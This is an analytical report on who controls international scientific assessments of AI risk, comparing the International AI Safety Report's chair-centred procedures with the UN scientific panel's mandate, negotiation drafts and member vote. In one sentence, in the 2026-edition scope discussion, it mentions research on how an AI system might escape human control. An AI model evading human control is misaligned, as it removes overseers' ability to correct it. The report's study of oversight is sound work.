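# Who sets the questions in international scientific assessments of AI risk: editorial independence and policymaker input

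## What is an international scientific assessment, and where can governments steer it?

An international scientific assessment is a report in which experts from many countries synthesise and judge existing research for policymakers, without doing new studies. Governments have long relied on such reports for climate change, the ozone layer, biodiversity and radiation, and since 2023 they have also commissioned them on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Governments have a reason to take part in producing these reports, because they want evidence that bears on their decisions and that other governments will also accept. Scientists need the freedom to report what governments may dislike, because a report that reads like a diplomatic compromise has little scientific value. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on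 Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that heavy government involvement can compromise scientific credibility, but complete isolation from governments can make the findings irrelevant to them.

The finished report therefore depends heavily on procedural details that its readers seldom see, such as who drew up the questions and who could change the wording.

### What counts as a scientific assessment

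The US National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007) compares eight past assessment processes on climate, ozone and ecosystems. It defines an assessment as a collective process in which experts deliberate over existing scientific knowledge and synthesise it to help users with particular questions, uncertainties or decisions.

An assessment differs from research in that its authors do not produce new data. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which has assessed the state of nature for governments since 2012, rules out new primary research in its guide for authors but lets them re-analyse existing data and models to answer a specific question. Under the same rule, experts assessing AI could pool a model's published test results but could not run new tests on it.

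Expert advice is similar to an assessment, but it often ends in a recommendation. International assessments aim to be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive, which means that they inform government decisions without recommending what to decide. In practice, informing and recommending are hard to separate. According to the National Research Council, an assessment can demonstrate the benefits of policy options, and a chapter showing that one safeguard works and another fails strongly implies which one a government should choose.

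The conclusions of a scientific assessment should follow from the evidence, whereas the result of a negotiation is whatever delegates can all accept after bargaining over their interests. Several bodies nevertheless ask government delegates to approve the short version of a report, called the summary for policymakers, and this stage comes close to negotiation.

The National Academies committee also insisted that an assessment does more than repeat existing findings. Its authors have to decide which questions matter, which studies are strong enough to rely on, and how to phrase a finding when studies conflict. Because the data alone do not settle these decisions, outsiders can try to influence them.

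### The AI assessments so far

The UK government commissioned the first international assessment of AI risk at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, with the support of twenty-eight countries and the European Union. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was to lead this "state of the science" report on advanced AI (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, 2024). An interim version came out in May 2024 for a second summit, in Seoul, and the first full edition followed on 29 January 2025. According to the UK government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), 100 experts contributed to it, and its secretariat (the staff who organise the work) was at the UK AI Safety Institute. A second edition appeared in February 2026.

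The United Nations moved more slowly. In September 2024 its member states decided to create their own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and on 26 August 2025 they adopted the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) for it. The UN Scientific Panel has 40 members and first met in March 2026. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

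### Seven points of steering

In its guide, IPBES lists four stages at which its authors deal with governments: initiation, scoping, review and approval. If we count less visible contacts as well as these formal ones, there are seven points at which a government, company or donor can steer an assessment.

The mandate is the decision that creates an assessment and sets its task, limits and duration. Whoever writes it can exclude whole subjects, as the General Assembly did when it restricted its panel to non-military AI.

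Within those limits, the scope determines which systems, topics and questions an assessment covers, and therefore which risks governments hear about. The Bletchley report covered only advanced, general-purpose AI. This excluded recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which, as Pouget and colleagues point out, already have large effects on societies. If a question is left out of scope, a government that would dislike the likely finding doesn't have to dispute it.

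When governments influence the choice of authors, they affect which disciplines, regions and schools of thought are represented in an assessment's judgements. At IPBES, governments and observer organisations nominate candidates, and a standing panel of experts selects the authors from among them.

Rules about what evidence an assessment can use may keep a finding out before anyone argues over its wording. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) relies on peer-reviewed literature, while IPBES also accepts government and nonprofit reports and indigenous and local knowledge. A strict rule excludes more useful evidence in AI than in most fields, because researchers often publish important work outside peer review and companies keep much of the newest data to themselves. The UN panel nonetheless required a broad scientific consensus before including a finding, Ressa told reporters,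 according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). That requirement makes the report hard to dismiss as alarmist, but it also holds back early warnings. Ressa observed that in AI the evidence policymakers need often arrives too late.

Governments that control the wording can soften, blur or sharpen a conclusion the authors have already reached. At the IPCC, representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) lets governments review its drafts but does not ask them to approve the text.

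Control over release means deciding when a report comes out and who sees it. An outsider with that control can hold a report back until after the decision it should inform. Pouget and colleagues warned that tying the publication of an independent AI report to the outcome of a UN process would risk such delays. A year's delay might matter little in a relatively stable field like radiation science, but a year-old account of what AI systems can do is often out of date.

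Governments can influence an assessment through renewal and funding decisions even before they make them. Authors who know that a sponsor will soon decide on their next mandate may soften a chapter without being asked, and such influence is nearly impossible to document. Yet assessments also need committed sponsors. The National Research Council found that a well-defined mandate and consistent support from those who had requested the work contributed importantly to the effectiveness of the Arctic Climate Impact Assessment and the ozone assessments. Sponsors who provide that support can also use it to put pressure on an assessment. In the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, member states may decide whether the UN panel's terms continue.

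Government influence over an assessment's text is easier to detect than influence over its scope. When delegates change a sentence, the authors know what it said before, and anyone who has the draft can compare the two versions. An omitted question leaves no earlier version to compare. This is a reason to examine influence over scope as closely as influence over text, even though influence over scope appears milder.

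### The ladder of government roles over scope

Governments' influence over the choice of questions can range from nominal to total. Their possible roles can be grouped into five types, in increasing order of power.

| Role | What governments do | What an objection achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | They learn the list of questions once the experts have settled it | Nothing formal |
| Being consulted | They comment on the list or on the work | The experts hear the objection and may keep the question anyway |
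| Endorsing | They accept a list that the experts drew up | Governments can withhold acceptance, but they neither write the questions nor have a say over the answers |
| Approving by consensus | They must all agree on the list | A single government can block a question |
| Dictating | They write the list | The experts answer what they are given |

Governments' role in the UN Scientific Panel is close to consultation, since its co-chairs go before the General Assembly up to twice a year to hear views. IPBES gives governments more influence. Its expert panel and bureau prepare a first outline of a proposed assessment and report to the plenary of member governments, which decides whether to start the work.

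The clearest case of dictation is a national one. In the Global Change Research Act of 1990, the US Congress listed subjects that a climate assessment had to analyse, including agriculture, energy, water, human health and biological diversity, and required projections of major trends 25 to 100 years ahead. The law fixed the questions but not the findings, so even dictation, the strongest form of government influence over scope, does not by itself give control over the conclusions.

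Endorsement and consensus approval can look alike on paper, but they differ in who drafts the list of questions and whether a single government can block it. If every government has to sign before the authors may begin, one refusal stops the work, even if the rules call this step endorsement.

A body can also give governments a large role at one stage and a small one at another. Governments commission UNSCEAR's reports, which gives them strong influence over the choice of subject, but they have no power to approve what its scientists write.

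### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Researchers who study assessments judge such arrangements by three qualities, which *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) describes in detail. Salience is how relevant information is to the choices someone faces. Credibility is whether that person sees the information as scientifically plausible and technically adequate, and legitimacy is whether they see the process behind it as unbiased and fair to the interests concerned.

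The paper builds these up from a simple case in which one scientist advises one decision maker. The scientist has to find out what the decision maker needs to know, or the answer will be irrelevant. If a second scientist gives a conflicting answer, credibility also matters, because the decision maker must judge which scientist to believe. With several decision makers, each will also ask how the experts framed the problem and whether anyone considered their own concerns. International assessments have all of these complications.

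Cash and colleagues argue that information fails to influence decisions if any of the qualities drops below a threshold, however strong the others are. Their example for salience is the Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995. Its main audience, the parties to the UN biodiversity convention, had little interest in the questions its authors asked and largely ignored it. The early IPCC faced a legitimacy problem when participants from developing countries began to question the shortage of scientists and perspectives from those countries.

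A change in procedure that improves one quality can weaken another. When officials help choose the questions, the answers are more likely to be useful to them, but critics also have grounds to suspect that politics has biased the science. If experts exclude officials to protect credibility, this makes the assessment less salient because officials no longer help set its agenda. Wider participation can make the process fairer, but it can also change the framing of the problem so much that some of the original audience loses interest. These trade-offs are common, though Cash and colleagues also describe cases without them. For example, when an assessment dominated by northern countries brings in scientists from developing countries, it may gain knowledge it lacked, ask more relevant questions and win broader acceptance.

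The framework describes how people perceive assessments. Most officials cannot check the science, so they judge an assessment by which experts took part, which organisations backed them, and whether interests appeared to drive the result. Government involvement can therefore damage credibility even when no delegate altered a finding. A report can also seem credible and be wrong. The framework is a better guide to whether governments will use an assessment than to whether it is accurate. Judging how much steering reduces accuracy requires separate evidence.

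The paper gives an example of a working division of labour over scope. Farmers and state water managers in southwest Nebraska chose the questions for a model of the local aquifer, such as how a cap on pumping would affect depletion or what would happen if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Federal scientists did the modelling and put their work through peer review, and university researchers contributed the economics and agronomy. The manager of the local water district and a county agricultural agent acted as go-betweens. In parts of Texas without such go-betweens, local managers were ready to regulate pumping by the late 1990s but lacked the evidence to convince their constituents.

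The follow-up paper, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), claims only that efforts to put science to use are "more likely to be effective" when they raise all three qualities together. The evidence is case studies, and those in the 2002 paper concern water, fisheries, farming and weather forecasting. In Nebraska, the parties had worked together since the 1970s on a shared local problem. Governments negotiating over AI have no such history, and companies in two countries, the United States and China, develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Cash and colleagues concede that they have found no formula for striking the balance.

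For AI, Pouget and colleagues proposed giving scientists more control. An international group of independent academics would have editorial control of an annual report on the risks of advanced systems, meaning the final say over its content and wording. Policymakers would have a limited role, for example endorsing the scope of the questions the academics would answer.

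## Who controls the International AI Safety Report?

Under its published rules, the International AI Safety Report's chair, the scientist Yoshua Bengio, has final authority over its scope, writers and wording. The UK government released these rules on 1 February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit. Governments nominate advisers to the chair, but they do not approve the text or even endorse the scope. Their remaining influence comes from decisions around the report, such as appointing the chair and employing the staff, and most of it belongs to the UK.

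### The procedures of February 2024

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules in 33 numbered paragraphs. The opening paragraphs set principles: reports should synthesise existing research, include experts with a range of views, show where and why experts disagree, and make no policy recommendations. The process should be open, except where government confidentiality or security classification prevents it.

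Paragraphs 16 to 33 set out who decides what. The chair has ultimate responsibility for the report. Under paragraph 17, he takes advice from the Expert Advisory Panel, but he makes the final decision on the report's scope, the membership of the writing group, and the content, including the wording. He also appoints the senior advisers, a group of established researchers who guide the writers.

The Expert Advisory Panel began with 32 members, one each from 30 countries, the European Union and the UN. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) joined later. The panel's job is to comment on drafts, and it must meet at least twice during the work on each report, with the chair presiding.

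Under paragraphs 31 to 33, when panel members disagree about the content, the chair and the secretariat first try to bring them to a consensus. If they fail, the chair decides. The panel then receives a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees can have that view printed in a footnote or an appendix. A government's nominee can therefore object publicly but can't delay publication or force a change to the text.

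Governments are formally consulted on the report's questions, but the procedures don't require governments to accept them, so a government that dislikes a question cannot block it by refusing to accept it. This is a smaller role than the endorsement Pouget and colleagues had in mind.

Consultation still had some effect. In his foreword to the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) thanked the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope" and for later commenting on the full draft. He did not say which topics the panel added or removed.

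Official descriptions of the panel don't always match the procedures. On the day the rules came out, the UK government's press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, quoted Bengio as saying that the Bletchley countries would "all have a hand in its writing". The government's web page for the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, said the panel oversaw the work, which is more than advising on it. By contrast, the second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described the panel's role as "technical feedback only". Ministers have a reason to stress their countries' involvement, because it makes the report easier to defend at home, while the scientists have a reason to play it down, because they want readers to trust the findings.

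The UK government claimed that neither governments nor industry had any influence over the content of the 2025 edition. That is accurate only if influence means the power to decide what the report says, because government nominees commented on the drafts and the writers used the comments they found helpful.

### The influence that governments kept

The governments that met at Bletchley chose the report's subject, the safety of advanced AI, and tied its publication to their summits. The interim version and both full editions came out shortly before a summit. The first full edition preceded the Paris summit in February 2025, and the second preceded the India summit a year later.

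By setting these deadlines, governments narrowed the report's scope without discussing any of its questions. The interim report had about six months from commission to publication, and its introduction gives the limited time as the reason for covering only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Bengio wrote in a closing note that the lack of time had forced difficult decisions about scope and left important issues out or only briefly covered.

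As host of the Bletchley summit, the UK directly commissioned Bengio as chair. The procedures describe the chair's substantial powers in some detail but contain no rule for selecting, replacing or removing the chair.

The UK also supplies most of the secretariat. The staff work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and at Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec with which Bengio is affiliated. The January 2025 edition lists eight people at the UK institute and two at Mila, and the 2026 edition lists nine and five.

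On paper the secretariat handles administration, but several of its tasks involve judgement:

- It advises the chair on whom to recruit as writers.
- It works with governments to form the Expert Advisory Panel.
- It collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow.
- It advises the chair on making the report suitable for policymakers.

Collating comments is the task most likely to matter. Whoever summarizes the comments from some thirty nominees has to decide which are serious and which are duplicates, and a chair with a deadline will probably rely on that summary. The chair can still read every comment and overrule every edit. But the procedures don't require anyone to publish the comments or the replies, so outsiders can't check how well this stage works or whether the UK's views get more attention than others.

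The UK could not use its copyright in the report to keep a published finding out of circulation. The procedures made the first two publications Crown property, and the UK science department issued both in its own research series. The 2026 edition is also Crown-owned. But all three carry the Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt the text with acknowledgement. Crown ownership mainly affects how other countries see the report. Ireland's *Business Post*, for example, called it "UK-led".

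Governments choose the panel. The UK government's July 2025 list of members for the *International AI Safety Report* names nominees for 28 of the 30 countries, with two places vacant. About half of the 28 worked for a ministry or another government body. Türkiye sent a director general from its industry and technology ministry, and the United States, which is missing from the 2026 panel list, sent a government lawyer. Other countries, including Brazil, Chile, China and India, nominated academics, and Japan nominated a senior Sony executive. The British member was chief scientific adviser in the department that runs the AI Security Institute.

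An official on the panel may find it harder than a professor to separate a scientific objection from a diplomatic one. The Australian government's page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) calls its nominee "Australia's representative", although he is a research director at the national science agency. Officials are also useful to the project because panel members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, and someone inside a ministry is well placed to do that.

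### Ireland's dissent

Only one of the 32 members used the dissent rule in the interim report. The "Differing views" section near the end has two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member.

Seoighe first objected that the report's tone was excessively negative. Although the report stated that the future of AI is not predetermined, he thought its language could leave the impression that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this might weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

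In his second entry, on scope, he wanted later editions to assess the effects of generative AI on the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, and to include regulatory approaches alongside technical solutions. He also asked for a discussion of human rights assessments carried out before AI systems are developed and deployed, and called its absence a significant omission.

Seoighe was not hostile to the project. Before publication, he had told the Business Post that the report would be crucial to avoiding a last-minute rush to regulate (*UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety*). The printed entries give only his name and country, and he later described himself as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts, according to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), so the objections might have been his own, his government's or those of Irish researchers.

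The rule worked as written. Seoighe's objections appeared under his name, the report came out in time for the Seoul summit, and he was still Ireland's member in July 2025. The chair did not publish a reply, and the procedures do not require one.

It is harder to tell whether the dissent changed anything afterwards. The introductory page of the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), states that in most applications AI helps people and organisations to be more effective, a sentence that does not appear on the same page of the interim report. The addition could be a response to the complaint about tone, but many other reviewers had commented in between. Seoighe got little of what he asked for on scope. Neither later edition has a section on education or on human rights assessments, and the 2026 edition leaves human rights largely to other bodies. That edition did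 add sections on human autonomy and on society's resilience to AI-related harm, which come closer to his concerns.

Seoighe's objection was an easy test because he disputed the report's tone and coverage, not a finding, and represented a small country that supported the report. A harder test would be a major AI power rejecting a conclusion about its own conduct or companies. The 2026 edition finds, for example, that state-associated attackers are using general-purpose AI in their operations. Under the rules, a government that objected to this sentence could have its nominee's view printed in a footnote, but the sentence would stay. The government might also decide that a footnote was not enough and leave the panel, which the rules do not prevent.

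The tables of contents of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no section for differing views, though the rule also allows dissent in footnotes. If an edition contains no dissent, the panel may have agreed, or the chair and secretariat may have settled objections by changing the text. Readers can't tell from the finished report which happened, though the two have different implications for independence.

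### What changed between the 2025 and 2026 editions

The January 2025 edition examined what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how those risks can be reduced. It covered the most advanced systems of the time and more capable future ones, but excluded narrow AI, which performs one specific task or a few similar ones. It left military uses to other forums. It described the scope of any later report as "not yet decided".

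The 2026 edition keeps these three questions and the restriction to general-purpose AI, but narrows its focus to "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This changed the report's coverage, as the tables of contents show.

| Subject | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Own section | No section |
| Privacy | Sections on the risks and on technical methods | No section |
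| Environment | Own section | No section |
| Copyright infringement | Own section | No section |
| Global divide in AI research and development | Own section | No section |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | Own section | No section |
| Labour markets | Own section | Own section |
| Open-weight models (which anyone can download) | Among the risks | Under risk management |
| Human autonomy | No section | New section |
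| Societal resilience | No section | New section |

The 2026 edition also adds capability forecasts, made with the Forecasting Research Institute, and four scenarios from the OECD that range from stagnation to accelerating progress.

A subject without its own section may still come up elsewhere. For instance, the 2026 edition reports that people in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America use AI far less than people in the leading countries. The cuts are still large. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what the narrower focus left out. The global divide and market concentration also lost their sections, but the footnote doesn't mention them.

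In his note to the interim report, Bengio picked out the global divide and the environment for more detailed treatment in the next edition. Each had its own section in January 2025, but both sections were gone a year later.

Bengio and colleagues give two main reasons for the narrower scope. The first is that uncertainty is greatest at the frontier, so a rigorous synthesis is most useful to policymakers there. The second is that a narrower report complements other work, including the UN Scientific Panel's. They also cite the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments at the 2023 summit stressed particular safety risks at the frontier of AI.

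The first reason is reasonable for a report with limited space. Governments can already find a good deal of research on biased algorithms, but much less on how an AI system might escape human control. However, the new limit is imprecise. The edition still covers effects on jobs and human autonomy, which it classes as systemic risks that come from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI. One could make a similar case for including market concentration. The authors had to judge what counts as emerging, and other experts could have decided differently.

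The second reason depended on work the UN panel had not yet done, because the panel first met a month after the edition came out. Governments that wanted an international assessment of AI's environmental effects, for example, had to wait to see whether the panel would provide one.

The Declaration also recognised AI's broader effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, as the 2026 edition acknowledges. The mandate therefore allowed either a broad or a narrow report.

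Under paragraph 17, the choice appears to have been the chair's to make. Bengio wrote in his foreword that it followed "extensive consultation", but he did not say who was consulted or what they advised. The edition mentions a planning phase from February to July 2025, during which he was advised by Daniel Privitera, lead writer of the 2025 edition, and Sören Mindermann, its scientific lead. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl became the new lead writers.

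The two shorter reports published between the editions, *First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, October 2025) and *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025), list Privitera and Mindermann as interim leads for 2026. The new scope probably took shape during the planning phase, under the people who had run the previous edition, but the 2026 report does not say so.

This makes it impossible to tell from the published account whether any government asked for the cuts. India, which hosted the 2026 summit, at least had reason to regret them. Its minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote in his foreword that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data. He listed concentration of power among the challenges the edition reviews, although it no longer had a section on market concentration. The chair could evidently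 drop subjects that mattered to the host of the next summit, which is evidence of independence but also shows how much one decision about scope can remove.

### The rules since 2024

The procedures were meant to be temporary. Under paragraph 14, the project should review and update them before publishing further reports. Under paragraph 15, the provisions that follow apply to the two publications of the first report, the interim version and the January 2025 edition. On a literal reading, the paragraph that gives the chair the final say therefore did not cover the 2026 edition.

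There is little evidence that the procedures were revised. The change log on the page that holds them, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), shows no change to the rules. Its latest entry, from 4 July 2025, records a new list of panel members. By then the planning phase for the second edition was nearly over. A later revision might not appear in the log, because the project moved its publications to its own website during 2025.

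The working arrangements stayed much the same. The 2026 edition again gives the chair ultimate responsibility and states that the writing team jointly had full discretion over the content. It also describes the review process more fully than the old procedures did. Specialists read early drafts, and then the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups comment on a combined draft. However, a finished report can only record that no government intervened, which is weaker protection than a rule published in advance that makes clear governments have no right to intervene.

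The arrangements for later editions are even looser. The UK government agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they settle on a long-term international home. The UK named Bengio as chair only for 2025, although he also chaired the February 2026 edition.

### Does one chair hold too much power?

The chair alone chooses the questions, picks the people who answer them, and decides any dispute about the answers. One objection is that a chair with strong opinions could bias the report through the choice of topics and writers, without breaking a rule or altering a finding. Bengio has strong opinions, and he has warned publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The UN Scientific Panel, by contrast, has two co-chairs.

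AI changes fast enough to make a slow report useless, and a chair who can settle arguments makes a fast one possible. The January 2025 edition covered evidence up to 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were far better than its predecessors' on several difficult benchmarks. Bengio added a signed note explaining the results and warning readers that AI had gained capabilities since the report was written. If thirty governments had needed to agree on the note, the report might have been published without it. The note also shows how much discretion the chair has, since he could put his own reading of new evidence at the front of the report.

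Concentrating authority in the chair also protects the writers, because a government that wants softer wording has to persuade the chair and can't wear the writers down one by one. Bengio wrote that it was important to him that the UK had agreed to the scientists' complete independence. A less prominent chair might have found it harder to insist on that independence.

Named authorship is one check on Bengio, the chair. The procedures require the project to publish the contributors' names and share the credit among them. Respected researchers would risk their reputations by signing a slanted report, and they can refuse to sign. The mix of contributors also offers some reassurance. The 2026 group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who share many of Bengio's worries, but also Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are well known for doubting predictions of imminent catastrophe. However,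 Bengio chose to include this range of views. The procedures call for it but give no one else the power to enforce it.

Outside review has broadened. About thirty civil society groups reviewed the 2026 edition, up from 19 the year before, as did 18 companies. Reviewers can point out errors and omissions, but the writing team decides which comments to adopt. Some reviewing organisations, including SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alan Turing Institute, also had someone on the 2026 writing team. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field and doesn't make their comments worthless, but it does make part of the review less independent.

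The right to have dissent printed is the check with the largest gap, because it belongs only to members of the Expert Advisory Panel, most of whom governments nominated. Writers and senior advisers whom the chair overrules have no such right, even though writers know the evidence behind a chapter best. Extending the right to them would have few drawbacks and would not slow publication, because the chair would keep the final decision.

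None of these checks works very well on scope, which makes it the least safeguarded of the chair's three powers. Reviewers can point out a mistake in a draft, but by then the planning is over, and adding a missing subject would take new writers and months of work. The project could strengthen the safeguards by publishing its proposed topics early, with the names of those consulted and the reasons for each major omission. This would not give governments a veto.

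The strongest check on Bengio as chair comes from outside the procedures. He needs the UK and the participating countries to keep supporting the project, and they can decline to renew his appointment. This makes him answerable to governments, even though the final say in paragraph 17 was supposed to limit their influence.

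## How much control did governments keep over the UN's AI panel?

Governments decide the broad subject of the UN Scientific Panel's work, who sits on it, when it reports and whether it continues, but they cannot approve or change what it writes. They also set almost none of its internal procedures, partly because they could not agree on them. Critics who doubt the panel's independence now focus on those procedures.

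### The terms of resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly created the panel in resolution 79/325. The resolution also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and other groups where the panel presents its report.

Paragraph 1 of the resolution requires the panel to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI by synthesising and analysing existing research. The panel can't cover only the dangers, but the resolution does not prescribe how much space each part should get. Within these limits the panel picks its own questions, and it may publish thematic briefs (short reports on single subjects) "as it deems necessary". The resolution does not require governments to accept a list of questions before the work begins, so once the mandate is in place, they have less formal say over scope than a power to endorse it would give them.

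Military AI is the only subject that governments ruled out. The exclusion appears in the preamble rather than the numbered paragraphs, but its wording covers the panel's own activities, and the panel treats it as binding.

The UN Secretary-General and governments share the choice of panel members. Under paragraph 3, the Secretary-General publishes criteria, holds an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly then appoints for three years. He must give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments, but he doesn't have to pick them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff cannot serve. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. Choosing 40 of them probably gave the Secretary-General more influence over the panel's membership than any single government had.

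The panel's members elect their own co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel has more freedom in this respect than the International AI Safety Report, whose chair the UK chose.

The resolution sets few rules on evidence beyond requiring the panel to rely on existing research. It does not limit the panel to peer-reviewed work, which the IPCC mostly uses in practice, so the panel can decide how much to use company reports or unpublished tests.

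The only rule on wording is that the annual report must be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive. The resolution has no clause on government review or approval of drafts, so the panel controls its text by default. But the resolution does not explicitly ban interference either, and a later resolution could add an approval step.

Governments set the panel's deadline by fixing the dates of the Dialogue, which met in Geneva in July 2026 and moves to New York in 2027. The Assembly did not appoint the members until February 2026, so they had less than four months between their first meeting and publication. Bengio told the Assembly in June that a comprehensive report had never been feasible, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatically generated record. The UN had announced an "inaugural annual report" for Geneva, but the panel delivered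 a preliminary one. The deadline narrowed the report's scope, as it had for the Bletchley report.

Governments created the panel without its own budget. Paragraph 10 provides for staff support "within existing resources", and paragraph 11 encourages voluntary donations, so the co-chairs have to ask for money. At the June session, where governments were commenting on the panel's work, Bengio asked them to keep funding its in-person meetings.

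Under paragraph 12, the Assembly could change or end the mandate in its 2027–28 session, before the current members' term ends in February 2029. The panel plans to publish its next annual report in May 2027, about four months before that session opens. That report will probably be the newest full one governments have when they decide.

### What changed during the negotiations

Costa Rica and Spain facilitated the talks on these terms, which ran from January to August 2025. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarised the first consultations in February, described a more active panel than the one governments created. The proposed panel would have watched for new developments, issued early warnings and started research on gaps in countries' capacity to use AI. A selection committee would have overseen nominations. The Dialogue could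 have suggested subjects for the panel to assess.

The first full draft of the resolution, from 19 March, still listed AI's capabilities among the subjects of assessment. By June the word "capabilities" had been removed, along with provisions for horizon scanning, new research, a selection committee and the Dialogue's right to suggest subjects.

Dropping "capabilities" from the mandate made little practical difference. The July 2026 report covers them at length, and its first main finding is that they are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Experts can hardly assess a system's risks without describing what it can do. Such broad mandate language constrains a panel much less than an explicit exclusion, such as the one on military AI.

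Some outside experts wanted governments to have a permanent role in the panel. In *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) tried to combine scientific rigour with political legitimacy. Their submission, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), proposed an advisory council of 40 member states, an expert committee of 15 to 20 people, and four working groups of technical experts. The Assembly instead chose a panel of 40 experts with no council of states.

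Successive drafts from the UN General Assembly show how the remaining terms moved over the summer.

| Term | June, second revision | 24 June, third revision | 17 July, fourth revision | 26 August, final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government nominations | Secretary-General considers them, along with others | Same | No mention | Secretary-General considers them |
| Cap on similar members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
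| Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Voluntary | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Hearings before the Assembly | One a year | Up to two a year | Up to two, with the co-chairs | Same as July |
| Military AI | Preamble describes the parent agreement as non-military | Resolution "focuses on" non-military AI | Panel's own activities must stay non-military | Same as July |
| Review in 2027–28 | Assembly must review the panel | Assembly may decide whether its terms continue | Same | Same |

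The military exclusion became stricter with each revision. In the UN General Assembly's second draft, it only described the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel. The third draft applied it to the resolution, and the fourth applied it to everything the panel does.

The change to the review clause is harder to interpret. Making the compulsory review optional looks like a concession to the panel's independence. But the new clause also mentions the continuation of the panel's terms, which gives a government that wants to close the panel an opportunity to propose that.

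Government nominations, which disappeared from the drafts in July and returned in August, were where the two main camps disagreed. Tony Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that developing countries wanted a larger part in nominating experts and a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the panel administrative and governance guidance. The Global North, he writes, "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". Oweke negotiated for the developing countries, so his description of the other side deserves some caution. The drafts fit his account, although they do not record who asked for each change. Developing countries got consideration for government nominees and a requirement to take into account candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. They did not get the guidance link, which appears in none of the drafts from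 June onwards.

Their position was not necessarily an attack on the science, because a country with few AI researchers has little chance of influencing an assessment through its academics, and a formal government channel may be its only way to do so. Rich countries had less to lose by opposing such a channel because their universities and companies were likely to be well represented anyway. But powerful states could also have used the channel.

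Both camps wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, and governments were also wary of the UN itself. Oweke describes UN agencies competing for mandates and donor money, and lobbying governments for positions that would strengthen them. Governments therefore wanted the UN to handle administration and logistics but stay out of the panel's working procedures and the content of its reports.

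Governments did not specify the AI panel's procedures. At the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of member governments adopts the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and decision-making. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and settled for a vague resolution. The panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs were left to draw up the rules. Some of the panel's independence therefore results from governments' failure to agree. It has more freedom than its predecessors, but governments may feel less bound to respect rules they never agreed on.

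### The vote on the members

The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus in August 2025. When it appointed the panel's 40 members six months later, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

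The US representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026), she argued that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. She said it should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

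The panel cannot regulate anything, so part of this objection does not apply to it. However, the panel reports to a UN meeting on AI governance, and a government that wants the UN to have no role in governing AI has reason to oppose both. Lovelace's quoted objections are to that role, not to the candidates' expertise or the panel's procedures, so stronger safeguards for the science would probably not have changed the American vote.

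Ukraine supported the panel but saw a potential conflict of interest in an expert Russia had nominated. Neither outlet gives reasons for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention.

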